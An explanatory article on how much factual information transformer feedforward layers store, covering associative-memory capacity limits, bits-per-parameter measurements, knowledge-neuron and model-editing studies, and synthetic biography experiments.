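# How many facts transformer feedforward layers store, compared with the limits of associative memory

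## Feedforward layers, facts and bits

Large language models can name the capital of Peru without looking it up. The answer comes from their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and researchers want to know how much a given number of weights can hold. Since 2024, experimenters have trained models on invented facts and measured how much the models retain. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured about 2 bits per weight in *Physics of Language Models*. From 1969 on, theorists derived limits for associative memories, simple networks that return a stored item when given its key. The feedforward layer is the part of a language model that most resembles such a memory, and feedforward layers hold most of the weights in a typical model. Experimenters and theorists count different things, so comparing the measurements with the limits requires careful definitions.

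### The layer and its weights

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, by looking it up in a table of embeddings. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. In each block, attention first gives the vector at each position a weighted mixture of information from other positions. The feedforward layer, often called an MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the incoming vector. After the last block, the model scores each possible next token by comparing the final vector with a vector for that token.

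Why alternate the two? *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that attention's map from inputs to outputs is almost linear. A pile of linear maps does no more than one linear map, so the feedforward layer has to supply the nonlinearity. Leaving out small constant terms, its formula is

FF(x) = V·σ(Wx)

Here W is a matrix with m rows and d columns, V is a matrix with d rows and m columns, and σ is a simple function of one number, such as the one that turns negative numbers into zero. The m numbers between the matrices are the hidden neurons. Each has d input weights (a row of W) and d output weights (a column of V), so the layer has 2md weights. In the original transformer, described in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), d was 512 and m was 2,048, so each feedforward layer had about 2.1 million weights. When m is 4d, as it was there, each block has 8d² feedforward weights and 4d²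 attention weights. This is why *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) says that feedforward layers make up two-thirds of a transformer's weights.

Many newer models use a gated layer, V·(σ(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x), where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among them. A gated layer has three matrices and therefore 3md weights. To compare gated and ungated layers with the same number of weights, *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) reduced m by a third. The gated layer therefore has fewer neurons, each with 3d weights instead of 2d. Any statement about facts per neuron has to account for this difference.

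### What a fact is worth in bits

A fact here is a key with exactly one answer. The key usually combines a subject and a relation. For example, the answer to (Peru, capital) is Lima. "A city in France" does not qualify because Paris and Toulouse are both correct answers, and *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) excludes such cases for that reason. A common test of recall is argmax decoding, which takes the highest-scoring answer and checks whether it is correct.

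Facts differ in how much information they contain. An answer drawn evenly from n options carries log₂ n bits, so a birth month carries log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, and a birth city out of 200 carries log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. If month and city are independent, the total is the sum of the two. If some options are likelier than others, the answer carries fewer bits on average because it is easier to guess.

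Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people are a fuller example. Each person has a birth date (from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years), a birth city from a list of 200, a university from 300, a major from 100, an employer from 263, and one of two pronouns. These attributes total 47.6 bits per person, excluding the name. The biographies also mention the city where the person works, but this adds no bits because the employer's headquarters determines it.

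A memory's size in bits limits how many facts it can store, whatever its design. With N keys and n options for each, there are n^N possible tables of facts, while a memory of B bits has only 2^B possible states. To store any possible table without error, the memory needs at least N·log₂ n bits. A million birth cities thus need about 7.6 million bits. Nichani and colleagues prove a version of this bound for models that make errors. The argument works only for facts drawn at random, since a designer could build one fixed table into the program itself and need no weights. This is a large part of why the experiments use invented people and random strings.

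### Three pairs in one matrix

An associative memory stores pairs of vectors, each made up of a key and a value. The simplest way to store them is the Hebbian rule, which adds up the outer products of each value with its key. The outer product of v and k is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is vᵢ times kⱼ. Multiplying this matrix by a vector q gives v scaled by the overlap (the dot product) of k and q. Multiplying the sum of the outer products by q therefore gives the sum of all the stored values, each scaled by the overlap of its key with q.

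Three pairs are enough to see what goes right and wrong. Let every vector have two numbers and length 1:

- Paris (1, 0) goes with France (1, 0)
- Lima (0, 1) goes with Peru (0, 1)
- Oslo (0.6, 0.8) goes with Norway (−0.6, 0.8)

The three outer products add up to a matrix with rows (0.64, −0.48) and (0.48, 1.64). Multiplying this matrix by the key for Paris gives (0.64, 0.48), which is the sum of the signal, (1, 0), the value stored with Paris, and cross-talk from the other pairs. Lima's key is at right angles to Paris's key and contributes nothing. Oslo's key overlaps with Paris's key by 0.6, so it adds 0.6 times the vector for Norway, giving cross-talk of (−0.36, 0.48).

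The output is some way off the stored value. Argmax decoding still gets it right, as the scores of all three keys against all three answers make clear:

| Key presented | Score of France | Score of Peru | Score of Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Lima | −0.48 | 1.64 | 1.60 |
| Oslo | 0.00 | 1.60 | 1.28 |

Paris decodes correctly to France with a decoding margin of 0.16, the gap between France and the strongest rival. Lima also decodes correctly, but with a margin of only 0.04. Oslo decodes incorrectly to Peru because its cross-talk, (0.6, 0.8), cancels the first number of the Norway vector and doubles the second, leaving a vector that points in the same direction as Peru's.

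Keys at right angles to each other produce no cross-talk, but a space of d dimensions has room for only d such keys, so with more than d, some must overlap. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* that for N random keys, the ratio of cross-talk to signal, measured in squared length, grows roughly as N/d.

The failure for Oslo comes from the Hebbian rule, not the size of the matrix. A matrix with rows (−1, −1) and (−3, 4) also has four weights, and it gets all three answers right. Adding outer products would never produce this matrix, but training can, because it searches over matrices. The literature therefore gives limits both for particular storage rules and for the best possible weights. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) works out the limit for the best possible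 weights in a single matrix.

A feedforward layer works the same way, with one extra step. The first matrix and the nonlinearity turn a key k, a list of d numbers, into σ(Wk), a longer list of m numbers. The second matrix can then store outer products of values with these longer lists. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse gated layers this way and split the decoding margin into signal and cross-talk, as above.

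### Bits per parameter

Older papers often state capacity as a number of patterns, which can mislead because a pattern in one model may hold much more information than a pattern in another. Giorlandino and colleagues recall two classical results. A Hopfield network, in which d units all connect to one another, stores about 0.14d patterns, and a perceptron, a single neuron that sorts inputs into two classes, also stores a number of patterns proportional to d. Each Hopfield pattern is a list of d yes-or-no values, worth up to d bits, while the perceptron stores only the class of each input, worth at most one bit. The Hopfield network therefore holds far more information, but it also has about d² weights to hold it in, compared with d for the perceptron.

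Bits per parameter puts such cases on one scale. It is the information stored about the data, in bits, divided by the number of trainable weights. Older literature uses the term bits per synapse. Both the stored information and the weights can be counted in more than one way.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained one-block transformers on random triples of subject, relation and object, and looked for the smallest model that recalled every one. Their largest set had 49,920 facts with 16,640 possible objects, which comes to about 14 bits per fact and 700,000 bits in total. The model that stored it had only 4,617 weights outside the embedding table. If these weights held all the information, each would store about 150 bits, far more than a 16-bit or even a 32-bit number can hold. Most of the information must therefore be in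 the embedding table, which made up 99% of all weights at this size. With the table included, the model stored roughly 2.2 bits per weight.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, describe a mechanism that would produce this. The embedding of each subject contains all its answers, superimposed, and the feedforward layer only selects the one that fits the relation. Theorists such as Nichani and colleagues instead leave the embedding table out of the count and treat embeddings as fixed and random, so the matrices must store all the facts. An average measured over a whole model therefore does not show how much its feedforward layers store. Allen-Zhu and Li found that even models without any feedforward layers store close to the usual 2 bits per parameter after long training.

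The number of bits stored per weight also depends on where the weights are in the network. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) froze a small language model and trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to memorize random tokens. An adapter on the feedforward matrices stored 3.06 bits per trainable weight, while one of nearly equal size on the attention matrices stored 2.03. Stopping training at 16,000 steps instead of 256,000 lowered the measured storage by 14 to 34%.

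Numerical precision limits how much a weight can store, since an 8-bit weight cannot hold more than 8 bits. In practice, models stay well below this limit. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision raised capacity by only 9%. In theory, precision can matter much more. Nichani and colleagues mention constructions that memorize N labels with only about √N weights, but each weight then needs about √N bits, so the total is still about N bits.

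Methods also differ in how they treat errors. Suppose a model gives the right city, out of 200, a probability of one half. Argmax decoding counts the fact as fully known, for 7.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li use the model's probabilities, so they subtract one bit for the one-in-two chance, which leaves 6.6. Basareh and colleagues require perfect recall of the whole set, so a single wrong answer elsewhere disqualifies the model at that size. Morris and colleagues add up the bits the model saves in compressing each random string, without requiring perfect recall of any, and take the highest total over data sets of different sizes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues on data with random labels and got a different figure, about 0.78 bits per parameter.

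### What the comparison could reveal

Now that the units are settled, we can compare the measured figures with the known limits and consider what the result would mean for the neurons inside the layer.

In a layer with d = 512, each plain neuron has 1,024 weights. If every fact about a birth city had its own neuron, the layer would store 7.6 bits per 1,024 weights, or less than 0.01 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, one neuron's weights would be enough for about 270 such facts. So if feedforward layers come anywhere near the average for whole models, facts have to share neurons, though how densely they are packed remains an open question.

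If a layer stores far fewer facts than the limits allow, it has spare capacity. It might store facts redundantly or keep wide decoding margins to protect against noisy keys, or training might miss the best weights. A layer at the limit would have no such room. Each neuron would have to serve very many facts, and reserving one for a few facts would reduce the capacity left for others. A figure cannot exceed a proved limit if both refer to the same thing. A figure above the limit would therefore point to a mismatch, such as a limit that holds only for the Hebbian rule or a count that omits the embedding table, and it would not support any conclusion about neurons until someone had found the mismatch.

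## Evidence that feedforward layers act as key-value memories

Comparing a feedforward layer with an associative memory makes sense only if the layer works as one. The argument that it does mixes two claims. The first, that the layer has the form of a key-value memory, follows from algebra and is true whatever the weights are. The second, that each hidden neuron holds one memory, is empirical, and much of the evidence gathered since 2020 counts against it.

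### What the algebra gives

The formula V·σ(Wx) is the same thing as a sum over the m hidden neurons:

FF(x) = σ(w₁·x)v₁ + σ(w₂·x)v₂ + … + σ(wₘ·x)vₘ

Here wᵢ is row i of W and vᵢ is column i of V. Geva and colleagues call wᵢ a key and vᵢ a value. The dot product of the key with the input, after the nonlinearity, is the value's weight in the sum. An older design, neural memory, has the same formula except that its weights pass through a softmax, which makes them add up to 1. Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key detects some pattern in the text so far, and that its value favours the tokens likely to come next.

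This formula fits random weights as well as trained ones, so it is not evidence of where facts are stored. It is also just one of several ways to split a layer into keys and values. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) describes another. Gradient descent changes a matrix by adding outer products, so after T training inputs the matrix equals its starting weights plus T outer products, each made of one input and the error signal it produced. On this reading the keys are the training inputs, and there can be billions of them.

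The small matrix for Paris, Lima and Oslo shows how far two such readings can differ. It was built by adding up three key-value pairs, but its columns give only two: the key (1, 0) with the value (0.64, 0.48), and the key (0, 1) with the value (−0.48, 1.64). Neither value is the vector of any country, yet both readings give the same output for every input. Each column in the second matrix of a feedforward layer belongs to one neuron, so the layer can store facts even if no single neuron holds one.

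### What triggers a single neuron

Geva and colleagues tested their conjecture on a 16-layer language model with 247 million weights, trained on over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each feedforward layer has 4,096 hidden neurons, for a total of 65,536. They sampled ten neurons per layer, computed each one's activation on every prefix of every training sentence ("I", "I love", "I love dogs"), and kept the 25 prefixes that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25.

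The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65 to 80% of the prefixes. Most patterns in layers 1 to 9 were shallow, such as that of a first-layer neuron that responded to text ending in the word "substitutes". Semantic patterns became more common in higher layers, where a neuron in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows. But the average neuron had 3.6 patterns, which fits poorly with the idea that each neuron stores one memory.

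The top 25 prefixes that the students saw for each neuron are also an extreme sample. On a typical input, 10 to 50% of the neurons in a layer were active, or roughly 400 to 2,000 of them. An average neuron must then be active on at least a tenth of all inputs, or something like ten million prefixes in the training text.

To test the values, Geva and colleagues scored each vᵢ against the vectors of all output tokens and took the highest-scoring token as the value's prediction. They compared this prediction with the token that followed the neuron's top prefix. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 on, agreement rose to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a random guess. So keys and values in the upper layers are linked, but this simple test does not detect the link for more than 96% of neurons. In one strong case, a value in layer 15 predicted "part", which correctly continued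 92% of the neuron's top 50 prefixes.

A feedforward layer combines hundreds of active neurons into one prediction. In at least 68% of 4,000 test prefixes, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every value in it. When a value did match the layer, the token was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases. The model then adds the layer's output to the vector already passing through it, and the result is again usually a compromise. When this addition changed the top token, the new one was rarely the layer's own top token.

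### Knowledge neurons

These tests concerned patterns in text and the words that follow them. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied facts, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They used BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks, and 27,738 facts from 34 relations, with about nine wordings per relation.

To find the neurons behind a fact, they raised one neuron's activation in 20 steps from zero to its normal value and added up how sensitive the probability of the right answer was at each step. In symbols, with a for the normal activation and P for that probability, the neuron's score is

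a · ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum for most wordings of the fact, which left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. This number does not measure how many neurons a fact needs, because they adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average fell between 2 and 5.

Experiments that changed neurons' activations provide better evidence. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active shifted the probability by less than 2% either way. Two facts with the same relation had 1.23 of their neurons in common on average, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations, so some of a fact's neurons probably respond more to the relation than to the fact itself.

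Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts by subtracting the old answer's vector from the neurons' output weights and adding a multiple of the new answer's vector. The new answer became the model's top prediction 34% of the time, compared with 0% when they edited random neurons. That is a surprisingly large effect for four neurons out of 36,864, but silencing them still left about 71% of the right answer's probability in place.

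### Tracing and editing in the middle layers

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) studied whole layers. Its method, causal tracing, runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal. The second adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which spoils the answer. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one internal vector to its value from the normal run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector carried information about the fact.

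In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the contributions of feedforward layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring those of attention recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feedforward layers in the middle of the model look up properties of the subject, and that attention later carries these to the end of the prompt.

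They tested this by writing new facts into one layer, with a method called ROME. It treats the second matrix V as an associative memory in which the key is the whole list of hidden activations. To make the Space Needle a landmark of Paris, ROME proceeds as follows:

- It averages the hidden activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over a set of random contexts, which gives a key k.
- It searches for an output vector v that makes the model answer "Paris".
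- It adds one outer product to V, so that V now maps k exactly to v.

The added matrix is Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. C records how the hidden activations for ordinary text overlap, and Λ is the error v − Vk, scaled so that the new matrix maps k exactly to v. Without C, this would be the Hebbian rule applied to the error. C⁻¹ turns the update away from directions that other keys use heavily, which reduces cross-talk.

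In 7,500 tests with false facts, the edit made the new answer more likely than the old one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For related subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was still more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Editing the neurons identified by Dai and colleagues' method succeeded in only 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% for the unedited model.

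Meng and colleagues note that their view differs from the per-neuron view of Geva and colleagues. ROME's outer product changes the output weights of practically every neuron active for the subject in the edited layer. ROME's success therefore supports the idea that the second matrix works as an associative memory, but not the idea that one neuron, or four, holds the fact.

### Does a successful edit show where a fact was?

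Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best in the layers that tracing identifies. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could state correctly, and edited each one in nine different layers. At layer 6, the usual choice, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13). Across layers, the layer edited explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding each fact's tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

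The reason seems to be that ROME works in almost any layer. It achieved over 96% of the possible improvement in every layer tested except the last. Each layer adds to a running total, so a strong edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. A successful edit in layer 6 is therefore poor evidence that the original fact was stored there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes a starker case, in which editing a single attention head worked as well as retraining the whole model, although the behaviour was not localised in that head.

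This weakens the argument from editing but not the argument from tracing, which later work has retested separately. For the location of the Eiffel Tower, *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports a peak at layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt. Single layers are evidently too fine a scale, but the results hold up better at a coarser one. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with two other methods, one based on gradients and one that disables feedforward layers, in two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. The rankings of layers agreed closely, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. Tracing also matched the best layers for editing in one model (0.98), but much less closely in the other (0.33).

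Models also differ in how much they rely on feedforward layers and attention to recall facts. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that in models based on Qwen, the earliest attention layers contribute more to recalling facts than the feedforward layers do. Garcia and colleagues still regard the probing and editing studies as strong evidence that feedforward layers store facts. That seems fair for the GPT-style models used in most of this work, but feedforward layers are not the only possible place to store facts, since even models without them can do so.

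### Facts or word patterns?

Another objection concerns what the neurons contain. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar, and it worked just as well. In BERT it picked out one neuron for "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". Silencing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it did the same to "scattered", which is not plural but tends to appear before plural nouns. The neuron apparently tracks which words go together. Silencing such neurons also changed which word the model chose in at most 5.2% of cases.

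ROME edits were also brittle. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still continued the prompt "Ottawa" by stating that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues conclude that feedforward layers store patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

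Much of this is irrelevant to capacity, because an association that runs in only one direction and depends on a particular word still takes up bits. (Meng and colleagues had themselves said that reversing a fact requires a second edit.) The finding about grammar matters more because it means that the same layers also store things other than facts.

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, challenges the idea of knowledge neurons more directly. He applied Dai's method to 20 factual prompts in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. Eight neurons each came up in 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts, whereas a method that found the neurons for individual facts should have picked different ones for Paris and Jupiter. Silencing the top 20 neurons for a prompt raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average, because these neurons mostly promote words such as "the" and "in".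 A high score on Dai's measure therefore shows that a neuron influences the answer, but not necessarily that it stores the fact. However, Balogh tested only the last layer of one small model, while Meng and colleagues placed recall in the middle layers, and he leaves open whether his result holds for BERT.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) adds some evidence for specialised neurons. It looked for neurons that respond to one person or thing across many prompts, and found candidates in the early layers of seven models. They were clear and consistent only in Qwen2.5-7B, where they had corresponding effects on the model's answers. Such a neuron may only identify the subject, so that other parts of the model can supply the facts about it.

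### Neurons against learned features

Single neurons may be the wrong unit to study if they respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers have therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. The researchers hope that each direction, called a feature, represents a single concept. A transcoder is similar, but it is trained to imitate the feedforward layer itself.

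Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much better such features are than the layer's own neurons. They ran both through the same benchmark in five models. Two of its measures are probing, which tests how well a few units can detect a given property of the text, and automatic explanation, in which a language model describes a unit in words and then uses the description to predict when the unit will be active. One of the researchers also judged 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the results were:

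| Measure | All neurons | Only the ten most active neurons | Sparse autoencoder | Neurons with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing accuracy | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Automatic explanation | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.679 |
| Units without a clear pattern, out of 50 | 36 | 32 | 35 | not judged |

Neurons do nearly as well as the learned features. But neurons with random weights are not far behind on the two automatic measures, so these measures are poor at distinguishing good units from meaningless ones. The human judge couldn't make sense of about 70% of the units in either group. Geva's students found a pattern in every neuron, but a pattern had to appear in only three of a neuron's 25 texts, whereas Ye and colleagues required a clear pattern across ten. For facts in particular, however, *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) finds autoencoder features consistently easier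 to interpret than neurons.

Neurons look better when they are judged by their effect on the model's output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of units that reproduces its choice between singular and plural verbs. About 200 neurons were nearly enough, as few as with autoencoder features. For questions that lead from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, they found small sets of neurons for the individual steps, and changing these neurons' activations changed the answer. However, these results are for groups of neurons, not single neurons, and most of the measurements concern grammar.

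Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, explain part of the disagreement. Many transcoder features are copies of single neurons, and in late layers these copies account for over half of all feature activity. Neurons are about as consistent as transcoder features at their highest activations, but clearly less consistent over the full range, where their activations fall into several clusters with different themes. This fits what Geva and colleagues saw, since their students looked only at these highest activations.

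Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested 1,500 specific two-word phrases and picked the unit that best detected each one. With transcoders, the text that activated this unit most strongly contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases. With neurons, it almost never did, even though their combined activations were enough to detect the phrases with high accuracy. One person's birth city is at least as specific as a two-word phrase and usually much rarer in the training text, so most facts of this kind are probably also spread over many neurons rather than stored in a dedicated one.

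## Measuring capacity with synthetic biographies

Counting neurons is not a practical way to measure capacity if each fact involves many of them. Allen-Zhu and Li instead trained models from scratch on invented facts whose information content they knew exactly, and used only the models' predictions to work out how many bits the weights had to contain. They first reported their figure of about 2 bits per parameter in April 2024. In 2025 they published a short version at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, whose reviewers had seen the full paper.

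### Invented people and exposures

Each invented person has a three-part name, such as Anya Briar Forger, drawn from 160 million possible names. The person's pronoun and six attributes, from birth date to working city, together contain the 47.6 bits of information calculated earlier. A program writes one sentence per attribute, using one of 50 templates and shuffling the order each time, so the same person can be described in over ten trillion different paragraphs. This variety makes it hard for a model to rely on memorised wording.

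Allen-Zhu and Li generated sets of 10,000 to 20 million fictional people, joined the paragraphs about them, cut the text into 512-token windows, and trained models to predict each next token. Most of the models used GPT-2's design with a newer way of encoding word positions, and had between 1 million and 500 million parameters.

The experiments measured training length in exposures, where one exposure is one occurrence of a fact, in any wording. A single pass over a text can include many exposures to the same fact. One pass through Wikipedia might mention the capital of the United States a thousand times, and one pass through a large web crawl might mention it a million times. The main experiments used 1,000 exposures, with 100 for comparison. Training one model of roughly 250 million parameters on biographies of 10 million people for 1,000 exposures took 8.5 days on 64 A100 graphics processors.

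### From predictions to bits

The measurement starts from the model's loss on a token, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct token. Allen-Zhu and Li add up this loss over only the tokens that state facts. The usual score, the average loss over all tokens, would be misleading here because it includes phrases like "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members", where most of the words carry no information about anyone.

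A model that has learned the lists of options but nothing about a particular person has a loss of 47.6 bits on that person's attributes. The loss falls to zero when the model has learned all of them, so the number of bits learned is 47.6 minus the loss. A birth date accounts for 16 bits, and a model that has learned only the year gets credit for 7.6 of them. Confident mistakes reduce the total. For example, a model that gives the correct birth city a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of 10 bits on an attribute that accounts for only 7.6, which lowers the total by 2.4 bits.

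Names are less straightforward, because even a perfect model cannot predict whose biography comes next. At best, it gives each of the N people's names a probability of 1/N, for a loss of log₂ N bits. With a million people, that is 19.9 bits. A model that gave equal probability to all 160 million possible names would have a loss of 27.3 bits. The difference, 7.3 bits per person, is what the perfect model has learned about which names are in the data.

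To write down the whole data set, one would have to specify both who is in it and what is true of each person, so the two amounts add up. Leaving out either would undercount what the model knows. With N₀ for the size of the name pool, P for the number of parameters, and both losses in bits per person, the capacity ratio is

R = N · [(log₂ N₀ − name loss) + (47.6 − attribute loss)] / P

For each person, a model that perfectly memorizes the biographies stores 47.6 bits of attributes and, in a set of a million people, 7.3 bits for the name. The whole set therefore contains about 55 million bits, which takes about 27 million parameters to store at 2 bits per parameter. Each name contributes fewer bits as the set grows, from 14 bits with 10,000 people to 4 with 10 million.

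A low loss shows that the bits are in the weights because the earlier counting argument for error-free storage extends to models that make mistakes. Suppose the weights have M possible settings, and so can hold log₂ M bits, and suppose there are T equally likely data sets. Each setting assigns the possible data sets probabilities that sum to 1, so the probabilities from all the settings sum to M. However training picks the setting, the average probability that the chosen setting assigns to the true data set is therefore at most M/T. Taking logarithms shows that log₂ M must be at least log₂ T minus the average total loss.

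For example, a one-bit memory has two settings, while two yes-or-no facts can form four tables. The average probability of the right table is then at most one half, so the average loss is at least 1 bit. Since the table contains 2 bits, at most 1 bit is learned, which is the size of the memory.

As before, the argument depends on the data being random, because with only one possible data set, T would be 1 and the bound would require no memory. Allen-Zhu and Li's full theorem has a third term for when the model must also learn the lists of possible answers. They omit this term for the biographies, in effect treating the names of the 300 universities and the other options as already known.

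The denominator, P, also depends on which embedding rows are counted. GPT-2's embedding table has rows for about 50,000 tokens, but the biographies use only 3,275 of those tokens, and Allen-Zhu and Li count only their rows. The standard small GPT-2 therefore counts as 88 million parameters instead of 124 million. Including the unused rows would lower a ratio of 2 to about 1.4.

Synthetic biographies also avoid a complication in the experiment by Basareh and colleagues, where the embedding table made up 99% of the largest model. Names in the biographies are made of tokens that many people share, so no person has their own row in the table. In the 88-million-parameter model, the rows in use contain about 2.5 million parameters, or 3% of the total. At 16 bits each, these could store at most 40 million of the 176 million bits implied by a ratio of 2 bits per parameter. The rest must be in the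 attention and feedforward layers. In the smallest models, though, the table accounts for about half of the parameters.

### The 2-bit result

At 1,000 exposures, the best models reached at least 2 bits per parameter across the data sets, and no model exceeded 2.3. A peak could come from a single lucky run, so Allen-Zhu and Li also checked models with slightly more capacity than the data required. These models learned the data almost perfectly whenever it amounted to no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. The set of a million people contains 55 million bits, so any model with more than about 30 million parameters should learn nearly all of it, while one with 10 million could learn at most 23 million bits.

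The model's shape had little effect on capacity, although single-layer models did slightly worse. For sets of 2 million people or more, Allen-Zhu and Li trained only one model size per set at 1,000 exposures, chosen so that the model would store close to 2 bits per parameter, so there is less evidence at the largest sizes.

The result also holds for data other than biographies. In another series of experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person between 1 and 50 ID numbers made of random strings. They varied the length of the strings, the number of parts in each ID and the number of options for each part (from 10 to 10,000). Peak capacity was at least 2 bits per parameter in every setting.

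The wording of the biographies had little effect on the ratio. When every person had one fixed paragraph, repeated 1,000 times, the ratio was slightly lower than with fresh wording, apparently because the model used some capacity to memorise sentences. In a more realistic version, the language model LLaMA 2 wrote 40 biographies of each person, producing 22 gigabytes of text for a million people. The ratio again fell only slightly, so storing forty versions of a biography took far less than forty times the capacity needed for one. The fall was probably due to irrelevant details that LLaMA 2 had added.

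A model can store many bits of knowledge that it can't use to answer questions. To test whether the models could use the facts they had memorised, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned them on questions such as "What is the birthday of Anya Briar Forger?" for half of the people, then asked the same questions about the other half. The models could answer questions about most of the memorised facts, and only models at the limit of their capacity lost noticeable accuracy, by a factor of about 1.2. Earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, however, had found that models trained on one fixed paragraph per person memorise the facts but can answer almost no questions about them.

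*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) repeated the main experiment with models of 1 to 40 million parameters and up to 500,000 people, and also found about 2 bits per parameter. It compared ordinary models with looped ones, which run the same layers four times. Looping made no difference to capacity, although it helped with tasks that require combining facts. Capacity seems to depend on the number of weights and not on how much computation the model does with them.

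The ratio is a lower bound on what the weights contain, because it leaves out grammar, sentence templates and whatever else they store that helps with prediction. A later test with random strings, which measured the information in every token, gave about 3.6 bits per parameter. The number 2 is also Elizabeth Gardner's classical limit for the perceptron, but the biography experiments give no evidence that the two are connected.

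### Rare facts and poor text

Cutting exposures from 1,000 to 100 only halved the peak, to about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that this figure applies to moderately rare knowledge. It could also reflect learning speed rather than capacity, since a model that is still learning has not reached its limit. There is little evidence that much longer training would raise the peak far above 2 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures, and their largest set still reached only about 2.2.

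Real training text contains much more than clean facts. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li took only one eighth of the training tokens from useful biographies and the rest from junk, usually biographies of people from a set of 100 million. Most of these people never appeared during training, so the model had almost no chance to learn about them. The table shows capacity for the useful facts only, as a fraction of the models' capacity with 100 exposures and no junk.

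| Junk in the other seven eighths | Exposures of useful facts | Relative capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million random people | 100 | 1/20 |
| 100 million random people | 300 | 1/3 |
| 100 million random people | 600 | 1/1.5 |
| 100 million random people | 1,000 | 1/1.3 |
| 1,000 people, repeated constantly | 100 | 1 |
| Random people, but with a marker before useful text | 100 | 1/2 |
| Random people, but with a marker before useful text | 300 | 1 |

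The factor of 20 is striking because each useful fact still appeared 100 times. Repetitive junk did no harm, perhaps because a model can learn about a thousand people quickly and then has nothing left to learn from their biographies. The marker was a single special token at the start of each useful biography. The model was given no explanation of the token, but could learn to use it to treat the two kinds of text differently. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph.

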